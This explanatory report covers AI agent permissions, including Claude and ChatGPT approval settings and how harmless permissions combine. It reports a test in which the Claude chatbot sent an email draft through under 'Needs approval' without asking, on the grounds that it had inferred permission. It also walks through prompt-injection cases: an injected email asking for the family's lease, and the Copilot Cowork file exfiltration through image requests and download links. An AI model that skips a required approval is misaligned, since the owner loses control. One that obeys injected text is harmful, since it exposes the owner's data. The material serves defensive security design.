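# Telling Non-Expert Users What an AI Agent's Permissions Allow in Combination

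## How people give permissions to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a person by calling tools. A tool is one operation, such as reading an email, deleting a file or making a payment. Most tools that touch the user's own accounts and files first need a permission, which is the software's record of one thing the user has allowed the agent to do. People give permissions one at a time, often weeks apart and on different screens. What the agent can do depends on all of these permissions together, and on who else can write text that it reads.

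### Tools, connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A language model by itself produces only text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software, which gives it a list of tools with each tool's name, description and input format. When the model's output includes a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then continues and may request another tool. Someone who types "find the boiler guarantee" may see only the answer, after a dozen of these rounds in which the agent searches the mailbox and opens several emails and a PDF.

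The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is the common standard for linking agents to outside services. A company that runs a mail or calendar service can set up an MCP server, a program that offers tools for that service, and any compatible application can connect to it. The project behind the standard counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Users rarely see the name MCP. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls these links "connectors", and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls much the same thing "apps".

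In the Model Context Protocol specification, tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on the conversation, without the user naming one. The specification still calls for a human who can refuse, and says users must "explicitly consent to and understand" all access to data and all operations. It acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this, so application developers have to. It also advises against trusting tool descriptions, which come from the server, unless the server is trustworthy.

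Suppose the owner of a household assistant has let it read the family's email, open a folder of documents on the computer, browse the web and send messages. The folder holds tax returns, a passport scan and the lease. Each permission has a sensible, everyday purpose. The assistant reads email to catch bills, opens the folder to fill in forms, browses the web to look up opening hours and sends messages to the plumber. The owner gave these permissions at three kinds of moment, and the software did something different at each.

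### Connecting an account

The owner connects the mailbox first. In Claude, they pick the mail service from a directory, read a short description, click "Connect" and sign in. The mail provider then shows its own authorization screen, which lists the access the agent's maker is requesting.

People often have to approve everything on that list or nothing. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, a person who connects Google apps and leaves out a permission may get a message that ChatGPT needs all the requested permissions, and can fix this by going back and choosing "Select all". The person can connect fewer Google apps, but has to approve every permission for those. If the request covers both reading and sending mail, a person who wants to allow only reading has to block sending later, in the agent's own settings.

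Once the account is connected, the agent can reach roughly what its owner can. Anthropic says Claude inherits the person's own permissions in the service. For the household, that includes fifteen years of old mail as well as this week's bills. When a user connects a folder in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, the agent can both read and write the files in it, though permanent deletion needs a separate approval. Permission to "open my documents" therefore includes permission to change them. Cowork runs its code in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, which limits damage to the computer. But according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, isolation "doesn't change what Claude can read or do" through the access a user has granted.

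### Answering an approval prompt

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell the plumber that Thursday works. The agent writes the message, but before sending it, the software may show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the action. ChatGPT shows a card describing the app and the proposed action. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends also showing the tool's inputs (here, the recipient and the text), so that the user has a chance to catch private data before it is sent.

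Some of the buttons on a permission prompt also approve future actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four buttons that may appear. "Deny" and "Allow once" apply only to the current request. "Allow low-risk actions" approves the request and also lets later low-risk actions on the same account go through without a prompt. "Always allow", which OpenAI offers only for some personal accounts, does the same for supported actions generally. A user who is thinking only about a message to a plumber can therefore make a lasting decision about the whole account with the click that sends it.

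Browsing agents tie permissions to individual websites. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the user can allow a single action, decline it, or always allow actions on that site. Even with the last option, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information into a page, or grants an authorization. Some actions, including making purchases and permanently deleting email, are prohibited under every setting.

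### Setting a standing rule

A standing rule applies the user's choice (allow, ask or never) to later actions of the same kind. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 agent products on the market in April 2026. Fifteen used approval prompts, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. They object that the boundaries drift, because each "always allow" widens the agent's access and the products have no principled way to narrow it again.

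ChatGPT's permission rules range from "Always ask", which requires approval even for reading, to "Allow all actions", with "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" in between. ChatGPT, not the owner, determines which actions are low-risk as it works. OpenAI gives examples of actions that may need more review, such as sending an email, editing a file, buying something or sharing health information.

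Claude has two layers. Each tool has its own setting, each conversation has a mode, and what happens depends on the pair. This is how Anthropic described the result in November 2026:

| Mode | Tool set to "Always allow" | Tool set to "Needs approval" | Tool set to "Always ask" | Tool set to "Blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | Asks the user | Asks the user | Refused |
| Auto | Runs unchecked, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs, unless an automated check flags the action | Asks the user | Refused |
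| Skip | Runs | Runs | Asks the user | Refused |

The "Needs approval" setting reliably produces an approval prompt in only one of the three modes. Anthropic is making Auto mode the default on its individual plans. An owner who set message-sending to "Needs approval" and never looked at the mode might go months without seeing a prompt, because an automated check would be approving the messages instead. Anthropic warns that this check can miss risky actions.

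"Always ask" closes that gap, but Anthropic was still rolling it out in November, and it covers one tool at a time. Anthropic warns that Claude may be able to get the same information with a different tool, without asking. For example, if the owner sets "Always ask" on a tool that opens documents, but the lease is also attached to an email, the assistant can read it in the mailbox without asking.

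Changing a rule does not revoke access. In ChatGPT, an account stays connected until the user disconnects it. According to OpenAI, disconnecting it does not automatically remove existing conversations, saved files or memories.

### Five products in mid-2026

Help pages describe what the settings are supposed to do. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested the settings of five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode (which operates a remote browser) and Codex, OpenAI's desktop agent. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account. Where a product let users grant permissions, they gave it access to a Gmail account made for the experiment or a folder on the computer. They then asked for something the settings should allow, such as drafting and sending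 an email, and repeated the request under every available setting. Afterward, they withdrew the permission and tried again.

The Claude chatbot had three settings per tool at the time: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes went ahead without asking the user. For example, it created an email draft, and the browser's log showed that the software had tagged the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, but users who chose "Needs approval" could prevent the automatic approval only by blocking the tool.

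The researchers found no control in Cowork for revoking the agent's permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. The only permanent remedies they found were the operating system's own controls, where those existed, or uninstalling the app.

ChatGPT's permissions worked differently in its two modes. In chat mode, it asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, there were no permissions to set, and the agent opened Gmail through its remote browser without asking. Codex's automation was the most visible, with a switch for its automatic reviewer. The switch was off by default, but once it was on, the reviewer covered every tool in the session.

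Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 designs, nearly all from research papers, for letting users set an agent's permissions. Twelve try to reduce the user's work, for instance by predicting the right permissions from the request. Eleven express the rules in a formal language, and twelve enforce them with ordinary code or the user's own decision, which is more predictable than a second model's judgment. No design fully does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission afterwards, which most of the commercial agents allowed.

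The walkthrough describes the five products as they were in May and June 2026, and only from the outside, because all five are closed-source. Since then, both companies have changed what they offer. By late summer, OpenAI's documentation described ways to approve actions in advance. Anthropic has added an "Always ask" option. It has kept the "Needs approval" label, but now states that a tool with this setting can run without asking in Auto mode.

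### What has the owner allowed in total?

The household assistant's software now has four permissions. The owner dealt with each one separately, and any approval prompt covers only a single action, so it is unclear what the owner has allowed in total.

Owners may struggle to work out unaided what an agent's permissions allow in combination. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on simple tasks. Most tasks succeeded, but what the agents could do did not match what people expected, and the agents acted as if users already trusted them, without having given users reason to. The study was about general usability and did not test whether people understood permissions. Still, working out the combined effect of several permissions is harder than guessing what an agent can do with one request.

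What an agent's permissions allow in combination also depends on people other than the owner. Anyone can email the family, and the assistant will read the message. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, an email that looks like an offer of boiler servicing might contain a line telling any AI assistant to reply with the dates when the family will be away. OpenAI compares the technique to phishing, with the model as the target.

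The weakness arises because language models receive the instructions and the email as one stream of text. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the technology does not inherently distinguish between the two. Developers can train models to resist prompt injection and can screen incoming text, and Anthropic prohibits its browsing agent from completing instructions it finds in emails or web pages. These measures help, but Anthropic describes the remaining risk in Cowork as "non-zero" and advises users not to grant access to files with sensitive information. That advice is hard to follow with a household assistant, which is useful largely because it can access such files. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

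The owner is therefore asking about the agent's combined reach, which is everything it can bring about with all its permissions together, including what outsiders can prompt it to do through text it reads. Permissions that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. In analysing attacks on its own agents, OpenAI explains that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the household, email and web pages are sources. Sending messages and following links are sinks, because a web address can carry information out just as a message can. The documents folder holds most of what the family could lose. A full answer to the owner would have to cover all of these, along with everyone who knows the family's email address.

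## How harmless permissions combine into harmful ones

The effects of an agent's tools can combine even if the tools are not connected to one another, because the language model can copy anything one tool returns into a request to another. Once the household assistant has opened the lease, it can use the rent and the landlord's address in every later step, including a message to the plumber.

If the owner had allowed only the documents folder, the assistant could open the passport scan but could show it only to the owner. If the owner had allowed only messages, the assistant could write to anyone but would know only what the owner had typed. With both permissions, it can send the passport scan to a stranger. Neither permission screen mentions this, although both are accurate, because one permission covers only reading a folder and the other only sending messages.

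### The closure of a set of abilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a mathematical account of this. It starts with a set of abilities, or things a system can do, and adds rules. Each rule has a list of required abilities and a result, and a system with every ability on the list also gets the result.

The closure of a set of abilities is everything that follows from it under the rules. Finding it means adding the result of every rule whose conditions the starting abilities meet, then repeating with the larger set until a round adds nothing new. The process must end because the number of possible abilities is finite. Someone also has to specify the set of forbidden outcomes, *F*. A starting set *A* is safe when its closure, cl(*A*), contains nothing in *F*.

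The smallest interesting case has two abilities, "read files" and "send outside", and one forbidden outcome, "leak files". The only rule is that the two abilities together yield the leak. The closures are:

- cl({read files}) = {read files}
- cl({send outside}) = {send outside}
- cl({read files, send outside}) = {read files, send outside, leak files}

The first two sets are safe but the third is not, even though it contains only what was in the first two. This proves Spera's theorem that joining two safe sets does not always give a safe set. Spera writes about two agents that pool their abilities, but the proof is about sets, so it applies equally to a single agent that gets one permission in March and a second in June.

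The theorem depends on rules with two or more conditions, because one set can meet some of the conditions and the other set can meet the rest. If every rule had just one condition, such as "an agent that can read email can read the invitations in it", each result would follow from a single starting ability. That ability would come from one of the two original sets, so the result would already be in that set's closure. Joining the sets would add nothing, and two safe sets would always make a safe one.

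Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known that such rules behave this way, and security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. Spera's practical point for people who build agents is that checking each component separately, however carefully, guarantees nothing about the whole system. Similarly, a company could make every permission screen perfectly clear, and its users would still not know what the permissions allow together.

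The closure is most useful when one rule's result is another rule's condition. Many online shops will reset a password for anyone who can read the account holder's email. An agent that can read email and browse the web could therefore get into the owner's shopping account, and if the shop has a saved card, it could spend money. The first round of the calculation adds "sign in to the shop", and the second adds "buy things". The owner never gave a permission that mentioned payment. (Anthropic's ban on purchases by its browsing agent in effect deletes the last rule.)

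### Taking a permission away

Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. A system that starts with fewer abilities can't meet the conditions of any additional rules, so the closure can only shrink or stay the same. Within the model, removing a permission can therefore never create a danger. It also follows that every unsafe set contains at least one unsafe group that becomes safe if any one member is removed. In the worked case, the group is "read files" and "send outside", and the owner can give up whichever they need less. A larger set may contain several such groups, and the owner would have to remove at least one permission from each.

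With real agents, removing a permission can create a danger. Suppose an assistant can delete files and backs them up first. If the owner withdraws the backup permission, a mistaken deletion becomes permanent. The model cannot express this danger directly because its rules can contain "and" but never "not". A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), proves that the model is exactly as expressive as a very simple logic language. Adding "no backup exists" to the list of abilities would work around this limit, but withdrawing the backup tool would then add an item to the set, so the guarantee about subsets would not apply.

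The model also treats a permission as all or nothing. "Read files" is the same ability whether the file is a passport scan or a recipe, so every agent that can read and send counts as unsafe, even one that only sends recipes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a finer approach that tracks the data. Some folders hold classified files, and a violation means moving their contents to an unauthorized destination, such as the network or the conversation of a model running in the cloud. An agent can then have both permissions and still be safe. But someone has to decide which files are classified, which in a household means sorting the documents folder.

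Two more simplifications make the model overcautious. It treats abilities as permanent, although an agent that starts a new conversation may no longer have the file it read last week. Its rules also fire every time, although a prompt injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Spera leaves rules that fire by chance as an open problem. This problem matters for warning users, because software that warned of every possible harm would warn almost everyone and would not distinguish a likely theft from an unlikely one.

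A missing rule is worse, because it makes a dangerous set look safe. The closure is only as good as the list of rules, which somebody has to write. Outsiders may also be able to add to the list. Spera treats an attacker who brings new tool calls into a session as adding rules. Software can quickly check whether one given extra rule would make a set unsafe, but working out whether an attacker could make it unsafe by adding two or more is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

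### How many combinations a user would have to check

With *n* permissions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three.

| Permissions | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 12 | 66 | 220 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |

The household assistant's four permissions are few enough to check in combination. With twelve, an owner who spent ten seconds on each pair and triple would need about 48 minutes. A thirteenth would add 12 pairs and 66 triples, though its permission screen would look no more complicated than the others. The owner would need to check triples as well as pairs because three permissions can be harmful together even when every pair of them is harmless.

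Software doesn't have to check each combination separately. If the whole set of permissions is safe, every smaller combination within it is safe too, so one closure calculation covers them all. A person who doesn't know the rules for how permissions combine can't use this shortcut. The theorem doesn't show how common risky combinations are among real tools, but if a few of them cause most of the harm, people could learn to recognize those. Two short rules for doing so became well known in 2025.

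### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent these three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

Willison, a software developer, also coined the term "prompt injection", and the trifecta is a warning about one form of it, in which an attacker writes text instructing the agent to fetch something private and send it out. In Spera's terms, this is a rule with three conditions. The worked case needed only two conditions because an agent can leak a file by mistake. Untrusted content lets an outsider cause the leak on purpose.

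People can easily assemble the trifecta by accident. Willison partly blames the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. But a single service may supply all three ingredients. GitHub, which stores software projects, had an MCP server that could read public comments from anyone, open private projects and publish changes. A mailbox holds private letters and strangers can write to it, so an agent that can also send email could pass private information to outsiders. The household assistant therefore had the whole trifecta as soon as it could read and send email, before the owner had connected the documents folder or the web. Counting permissions can mislead because one permission, such as reading email, may supply two of the three ingredients.

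The agent's means of sending data out is the hardest part of a harmful combination to spot. Willison calls the ways to do this "almost limitless", and they include loading an image and showing the user a link to click.

Many vendors sell filters that try to detect malicious text, but Willison distrusts these filters. A product that stops 95% of attacks gets "a failing grade" in security, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker who sent twenty emails would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Willison therefore advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

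By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had a serious reply to this warning. Willison (2026) reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that the company commissioned tests of its coding agent, Claude Code, with the automated check in Auto mode turned on. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three current Claude models, and an Anthropic employee joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like to believe it, but doubts that any version of Auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job. More persistent attackers might also succeed. In a 2025 study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attackers who could adjust their methods got past twelve published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of these defenses,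 the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Claude Code's protection still tested much better than anything available when Willison wrote the original warning, and it lowers the risk a good deal for an ordinary user. But the tests covered 72 scenarios in one kind of agent, and a household assistant reads different material.

Other companies offer settings based on the trifecta. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could send data out. It does not stop malicious text from reaching the model, so an injection can still distort an answer. Willison likes it because the limits are fixed and do not depend on an AI's judgment. He considers the ability to send data out usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove without making the agent much less useful.

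*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that does this automatically for offices. In its example company, an agent that can read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. If a proposed set of permissions includes both kinds of access, the filter removes the external one. This rule is stricter than the trifecta because it forbids a combination of just two elements, in effect assuming that untrusted text will always reach the agent. Spera's result about subsets supports the design because, within Spera's model, a filter that only removes permissions cannot introduce a new danger. The filter can still block a legitimate task that needs both kinds of access.

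### An agent that emailed its own user

*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, May 2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Cowork, one of Microsoft's office agents. The agent could reach the user's files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, and could send email to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. That exception looks sensible, since a message from the agent to its own user does not seem to send data outside the organization.

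The messages could, however, contain images from outside websites. When the user opened a message, the software requested its images from those sites, and such requests can carry information. OneDrive can also create download links that work without signing in. A successful prompt injection could therefore leak these links, and an attacker could use them to download the files.

This attack combined access to files, permission to email the user, and the way the software displayed messages. The last was not one of the agent's permissions, so even a complete list of them would have left it out. The attack also shows the effect of a missing rule. Someone whose rules gave "emailing other people" as the only way for data to leave would have calculated the closure correctly and wrongly concluded that the files were safe. An approval prompt for messages to other people would not have helped, because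 the agent did not need to send one. Microsoft's agents remain a target. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (December 2026) covered new ways of stealing data through Copilot without a click from the victim.

### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses other harms, such as an agent deleting a family's photos on a stranger's instructions. Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap in *New prompt injection papers* and credits Meta with filling it.

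Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy input
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. The rule's name comes from a guideline for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Since 2019, as Willison (2025) notes in *Chromium Docs*, its programmers have been allowed to combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

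Meta works through the example of an email assistant that has all three properties. A spam message could make it collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. Removing any one property prevents this, at a different cost each time:

| Property removed | Meta's change to the email assistant | What the household would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with a first email from a new plumber |
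| B, sensitive access | It works without real private data, for instance in a test environment | Tax forms and searches of old mail |
| C, changes and communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Messages to anyone new without an approval prompt |

A is hard to remove completely, because a trusted friend may forward a newsletter, and the stranger's text then arrives under the friend's name. For a coding agent, Meta suggests filtering material by who originally wrote it. Ordinary email programs do not offer the household a similar filter.

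The rule applies to a session, so an agent can sometimes have all three properties at different times. Meta's example is an agent that browses the web without access to private systems, then permanently switches off communication and opens those systems. Any malicious text from the web is still in the conversation, but the agent can no longer send anything out. Spera's model cannot represent this switch because an agent in it never loses an ability.

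Willison liked the rule but soon objected that Meta's diagram labeled every combination of two properties "safe", including untrustworthy input with the power to change things. An agent with those two properties could do damage without seeing private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the third property, B, covers access to any system that matters to the user, whether or not it holds secrets, so an agent without B can change things only where the changes do no serious harm, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

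The rule still holds with this reply, but B becomes harder to judge. The family's photos are hardly secret, but losing them would hurt, so the photo folder has to count as sensitive. To judge this correctly, an owner has to consider what strangers should not be able to change as well as what they should not see.

Meta excludes some risks from the rule, including the agent's own mistakes and what it regards as less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. Some of that false information could cost the owner money, even if the assistant can only read the family's mail. A fake invoice could lead it to report the wrong bank details for the boiler repair, and the owner would then make the payment personally. Users may also approve an action without reading the warning, which Meta lists among the ways its designs can fail.

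The most common complaint about the rule is that useful agents need all three properties. The household assistant does, because it reads mail from strangers, fills in forms with private details and sends replies. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, particularly agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

One answer is to divide the work. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts reports of software faults, which anyone can write. The agent never reads the reports. A program gives each one to a separate model that has no permissions and asks it one question, such as whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" and turns any other reply into "unclear". A malicious report can still take over the separate model, but the attacker gains only some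 influence over which of the three words comes back.

In the household's case, this would work for a question such as "Does this email confirm Thursday?" A false "yes" might make someone waste a morning waiting for the plumber, but it could not cause the agent to send anyone the lease. The method would not work for "What does this letter say?", because a useful answer would be long enough to contain an instruction.

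## The confused deputy and capability-based security

A stranger's email has no permissions of its own, but it can lead the household assistant to use the owner's. Programmers met the same problem in the 1970s, in an ordinary program that ran exactly as written. One remedy was capability-based security, in which a reference to something also carries the right to use it. This also changes how people give permission, because they can choose a file instead of answering a question about files.

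### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. They could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging notes to.

Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so the compiler also wrote statistics to a file called STAT in a system directory, SYSX. Tymshare gave the compiler a permission of its own, the "home files license", which let it write to files in SYSX. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because it had the license, and the notes replaced the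 billing records.

The compiler was working for two parties. It had the customer's permissions because the customer was running it, and it had the license so that it could record statistics for Tymshare. The customer's permissions did not cover BILL, but the file opened because the license did, and the compiler had no way to indicate whose permission it meant to use. Hardy calls a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority leads it to use that authority for them.

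Checking the compiler's permissions did not help, because the compiler did have permission to write to BILL. Hardy considers checks that programmers might have added. The compiler could have refused to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to put debugging notes anywhere in SYSX, but some people might be entitled to put them there. It could have refused the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler for each new one. Even if the compiler's license had covered only STAT, a customer could still have named STAT and wiped out the statistics.

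The code that wrote the notes was correct when programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare added the license, for an unrelated purpose.

Tymshare's first fix was a command that let the compiler "switch hats" and open one file with the license and another with the customer's permissions. This worked for the compiler, but other programs needed more than two hats, and some permissions did not involve files. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down had fourteen "ands" and "ors".

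### A stranger's email in place of a file name

The household assistant is a deputy too. Suppose someone sends an email asking any AI assistant that reads it to reply with a copy of the family's lease, and the assistant does so.

| | Tymshare's compiler | The household assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who lacks the permission | The customer | The sender of the email |
| What that person supplies | A file name | Any text at all |
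| The permission that gets used | The license to write in SYSX | The owner's permissions to open documents and send messages |
| What that permission was for | Usage statistics | The owner's errands |
| What the check finds | The compiler may write here | The assistant may send messages |
| The result | Tymshare loses its billing records | A stranger gets the lease |

The check on the message succeeds for the same reason Tymshare's did. The owner has allowed the assistant to send messages, and the check has no information about who prompted this one.

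An agent is easier to misuse than the compiler was. The customer could choose only the file, and the compiler's code determined what happened to it, whereas an email can suggest the action, the document and the recipient to an agent. The customer also had to be able to run programs at Tymshare, while anyone with the family's email address can write to the assistant.

The checks that Hardy rejected would also work poorly in the household. A ban on messages to new addresses would stop the assistant from answering a new plumber, and a ban on sending documents would stop it from giving the landlord a copy of the lease. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever the family saved another one. Switching hats is also harder, because the software would need a reliable record of which words led to which action before it could remove the assistant's permissions when it acts on a stranger's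 words. A language model receives the owner's request and the email as one stream of text, so it does not produce such a record.

An agent's combined reach therefore depends on who can direct it as well as on its permissions.

### Capabilities and ambient authority

Most computers check permissions roughly as Tymshare's did. A program names a file, and the system looks up whether the person running the program may use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, because the permission applies without the program selecting it. The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens for the right people.

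A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. Levy's *Early Capability Architectures* dates the word to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described a hypothetical operating system based on the idea. Every computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object and specified what the computation could do with it, such as reading it but not changing it. In systems of this kind, the operating system protects the list, so a program can use an entry by giving its number but can't forge one.

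In a capability system, Tymshare's compiler would have held a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging notes would have handed over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. The customer had no capability for BILL, so could not have handed one over. The compiler would have used one capability for the statistics and the other for the notes, without checking any names. Hardy, whose company built the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, had worried that the capabilities would fill up the computer's storage. But Hardy reports that such systems were usually smaller than comparable ones, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms.

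Two ordinary Unix commands show the difference on a small scale. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, compares copying a file with "cp" and with "cat". The user gives "cp" two file names, and "cp" finds and opens the files itself. It therefore needs access to every file the user might ever name. With "cat", the user types the same two names, but the command shell opens the files and passes them along already open. "cat" needs access to those two files and no others. (Unix gives both programs all of the user's access anyway, so the difference is in what they need, not in what they get.)

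Removing ambient authority doesn't guarantee safety. A program that holds several capabilities might try each one until one works, and it would then be as confused as the compiler. Miller and colleagues recommend keeping each capability together with the purpose for which the program received it. They also want names and rights to be inseparable. If naming a file to a program always hands over the right to use it, nobody can direct a program to a file they couldn't have opened themselves.

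Miller and colleagues describe a way to revoke capabilities, which have a reputation for being impossible to take back. The owner's software gives the assistant a capability for a small program that forwards requests to the lease, rather than a capability for the lease itself. To withdraw access, the software tells the program to stop forwarding. The assistant and anyone it passed the capability to lose access at the same moment, but this doesn't erase anything the assistant has already read.

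In a 2015 mailing-list thread named after *Capability Myths Demolished*, Jerry Leichter thought the paper "cheats a bit" with answers like this. He complained that defenders answer each thing capabilities supposedly can't do with a neat extension to the model (quoted in Frantz, 2015). The go-between is at least an old extension. Miller and colleagues trace it to 1974 and name three later systems that used it.

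Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a capability can leak like any other text if it is just a secret string of characters, but most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data. The distinction matters for agents because they handle everything as text. In the attack on Copilot Cowork, for example, leaking the text of a download link meant leaking the file. It would be safer for the software around the model to hold the capability and show the model only a label, such as "document 3", because a stranger who learned the label could not use it to get the file.

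### Permission and authority

Miller distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which is what it can cause, including through other programs. Suppose one program is allowed to write to a computer's password file and a second is not. The second is allowed to send text to the first, which writes whatever it receives to the file. The second program therefore has the authority to write to the password file without having permission to.

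The stranger who emails the household is in the second program's position. The stranger isn't listed on any settings page and has no permission to open the documents folder or send mail as the owner, but can send text to an assistant that can do both. If the assistant follows instructions in that text, the stranger gains some of the owner's authority. Combined reach therefore covers both what the assistant is permitted to do and who can direct it.

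Miller compares several ways to work out who could end up with access to what:

| What one calculates | How hard it is | Can one rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who has permission now | Trivial | No, because it misses indirect routes |
| What everyone will in fact be able to cause | Not feasible, because it depends on what every program will do | Yes |
| What everyone could cause if every program passed along anything it could | Easy | Yes, but it rejects many harmless arrangements |
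| The same, but counting on certain programs to behave as their code requires | Harder, but often feasible | Yes, and it rejects fewer |

An agent's permission screens show only the first row. The last row is the most useful, but a language model contributes little to it, because nobody can inspect a model and be sure it will ignore a malicious email. The cautious assumption is that the model will pass along anything it can read. The tools around the model are ordinary code, however, so their limits do count. If the household's mail tool can send only to people in the address book, it can't send the lease to anyone else, whatever the model does.

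Miller stated these definitions informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal versions in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), using a small model of a programming language.

### Choosing a file as a way of giving permission

A solitaire program needs to draw in its window and save a score. Miller points out that on a conventional system it can also delete any file its player can delete. The player could run it with almost no access, but then it couldn't save the score to a file the player chose. A list of permissions fixed in advance is often a poor compromise, because what a program needs changes as it runs.

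A file picker, the window where a user selects a file after clicking "Open", offers a way to avoid this problem. On most desktop systems of Miller's time, the picker was only a convenience, because the program could have opened the file without it. Programs written for CapDesk, an experimental desktop by Marc Stiegler, started with little access to the user's files. Double-clicking a file, dragging it onto a program or selecting it in the picker gave the program access to only that file.

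A companion system, Polaris, did this for existing Windows programs. It ran Excel in a separate user account that could reach almost nothing. When the user opened a spreadsheet, Polaris gave that account access to the one spreadsheet. According to Miller, people who used Polaris regularly left macros switched on. (Macros are small programs inside documents, and malicious ones were a common way to attack Office users.)

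The user of such a system has no permission text to read. Someone who picks a spreadsheet knows which file the program is getting. The permission covers only what the user picked, so the user has little room to misunderstand it. *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) recommends that systems in general infer what a user authorizes from what the user points to.

In 2002, Yee published ten guidelines for secure interaction design. They include giving programs authority only through an act that the user understands as granting it, letting users see what authority each program has and take it back, and making the effect of an action clear before the user takes it. By Miller's count, CapDesk and an experimental web browser built with it followed eight of the ten. The household's four permission screens do worse, since none makes clear what the permissions allow together.

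CapDesk was a proof of concept. Outside reviewers found many vulnerabilities in the browser. CapDesk itself needed all of the user's access to hand out small parts of it, so a flaw in CapDesk would have exposed everything the user could access.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea from files to devices, which users can't pick from a folder, and to data inside other applications. Under this design, a photo app that needs the camera has to include a button supplied by the system, called an "access control gadget". A genuine press by the user gives the app access to the camera. Because the user grants permission by pressing the button to take a picture, no separate permission prompt appears.

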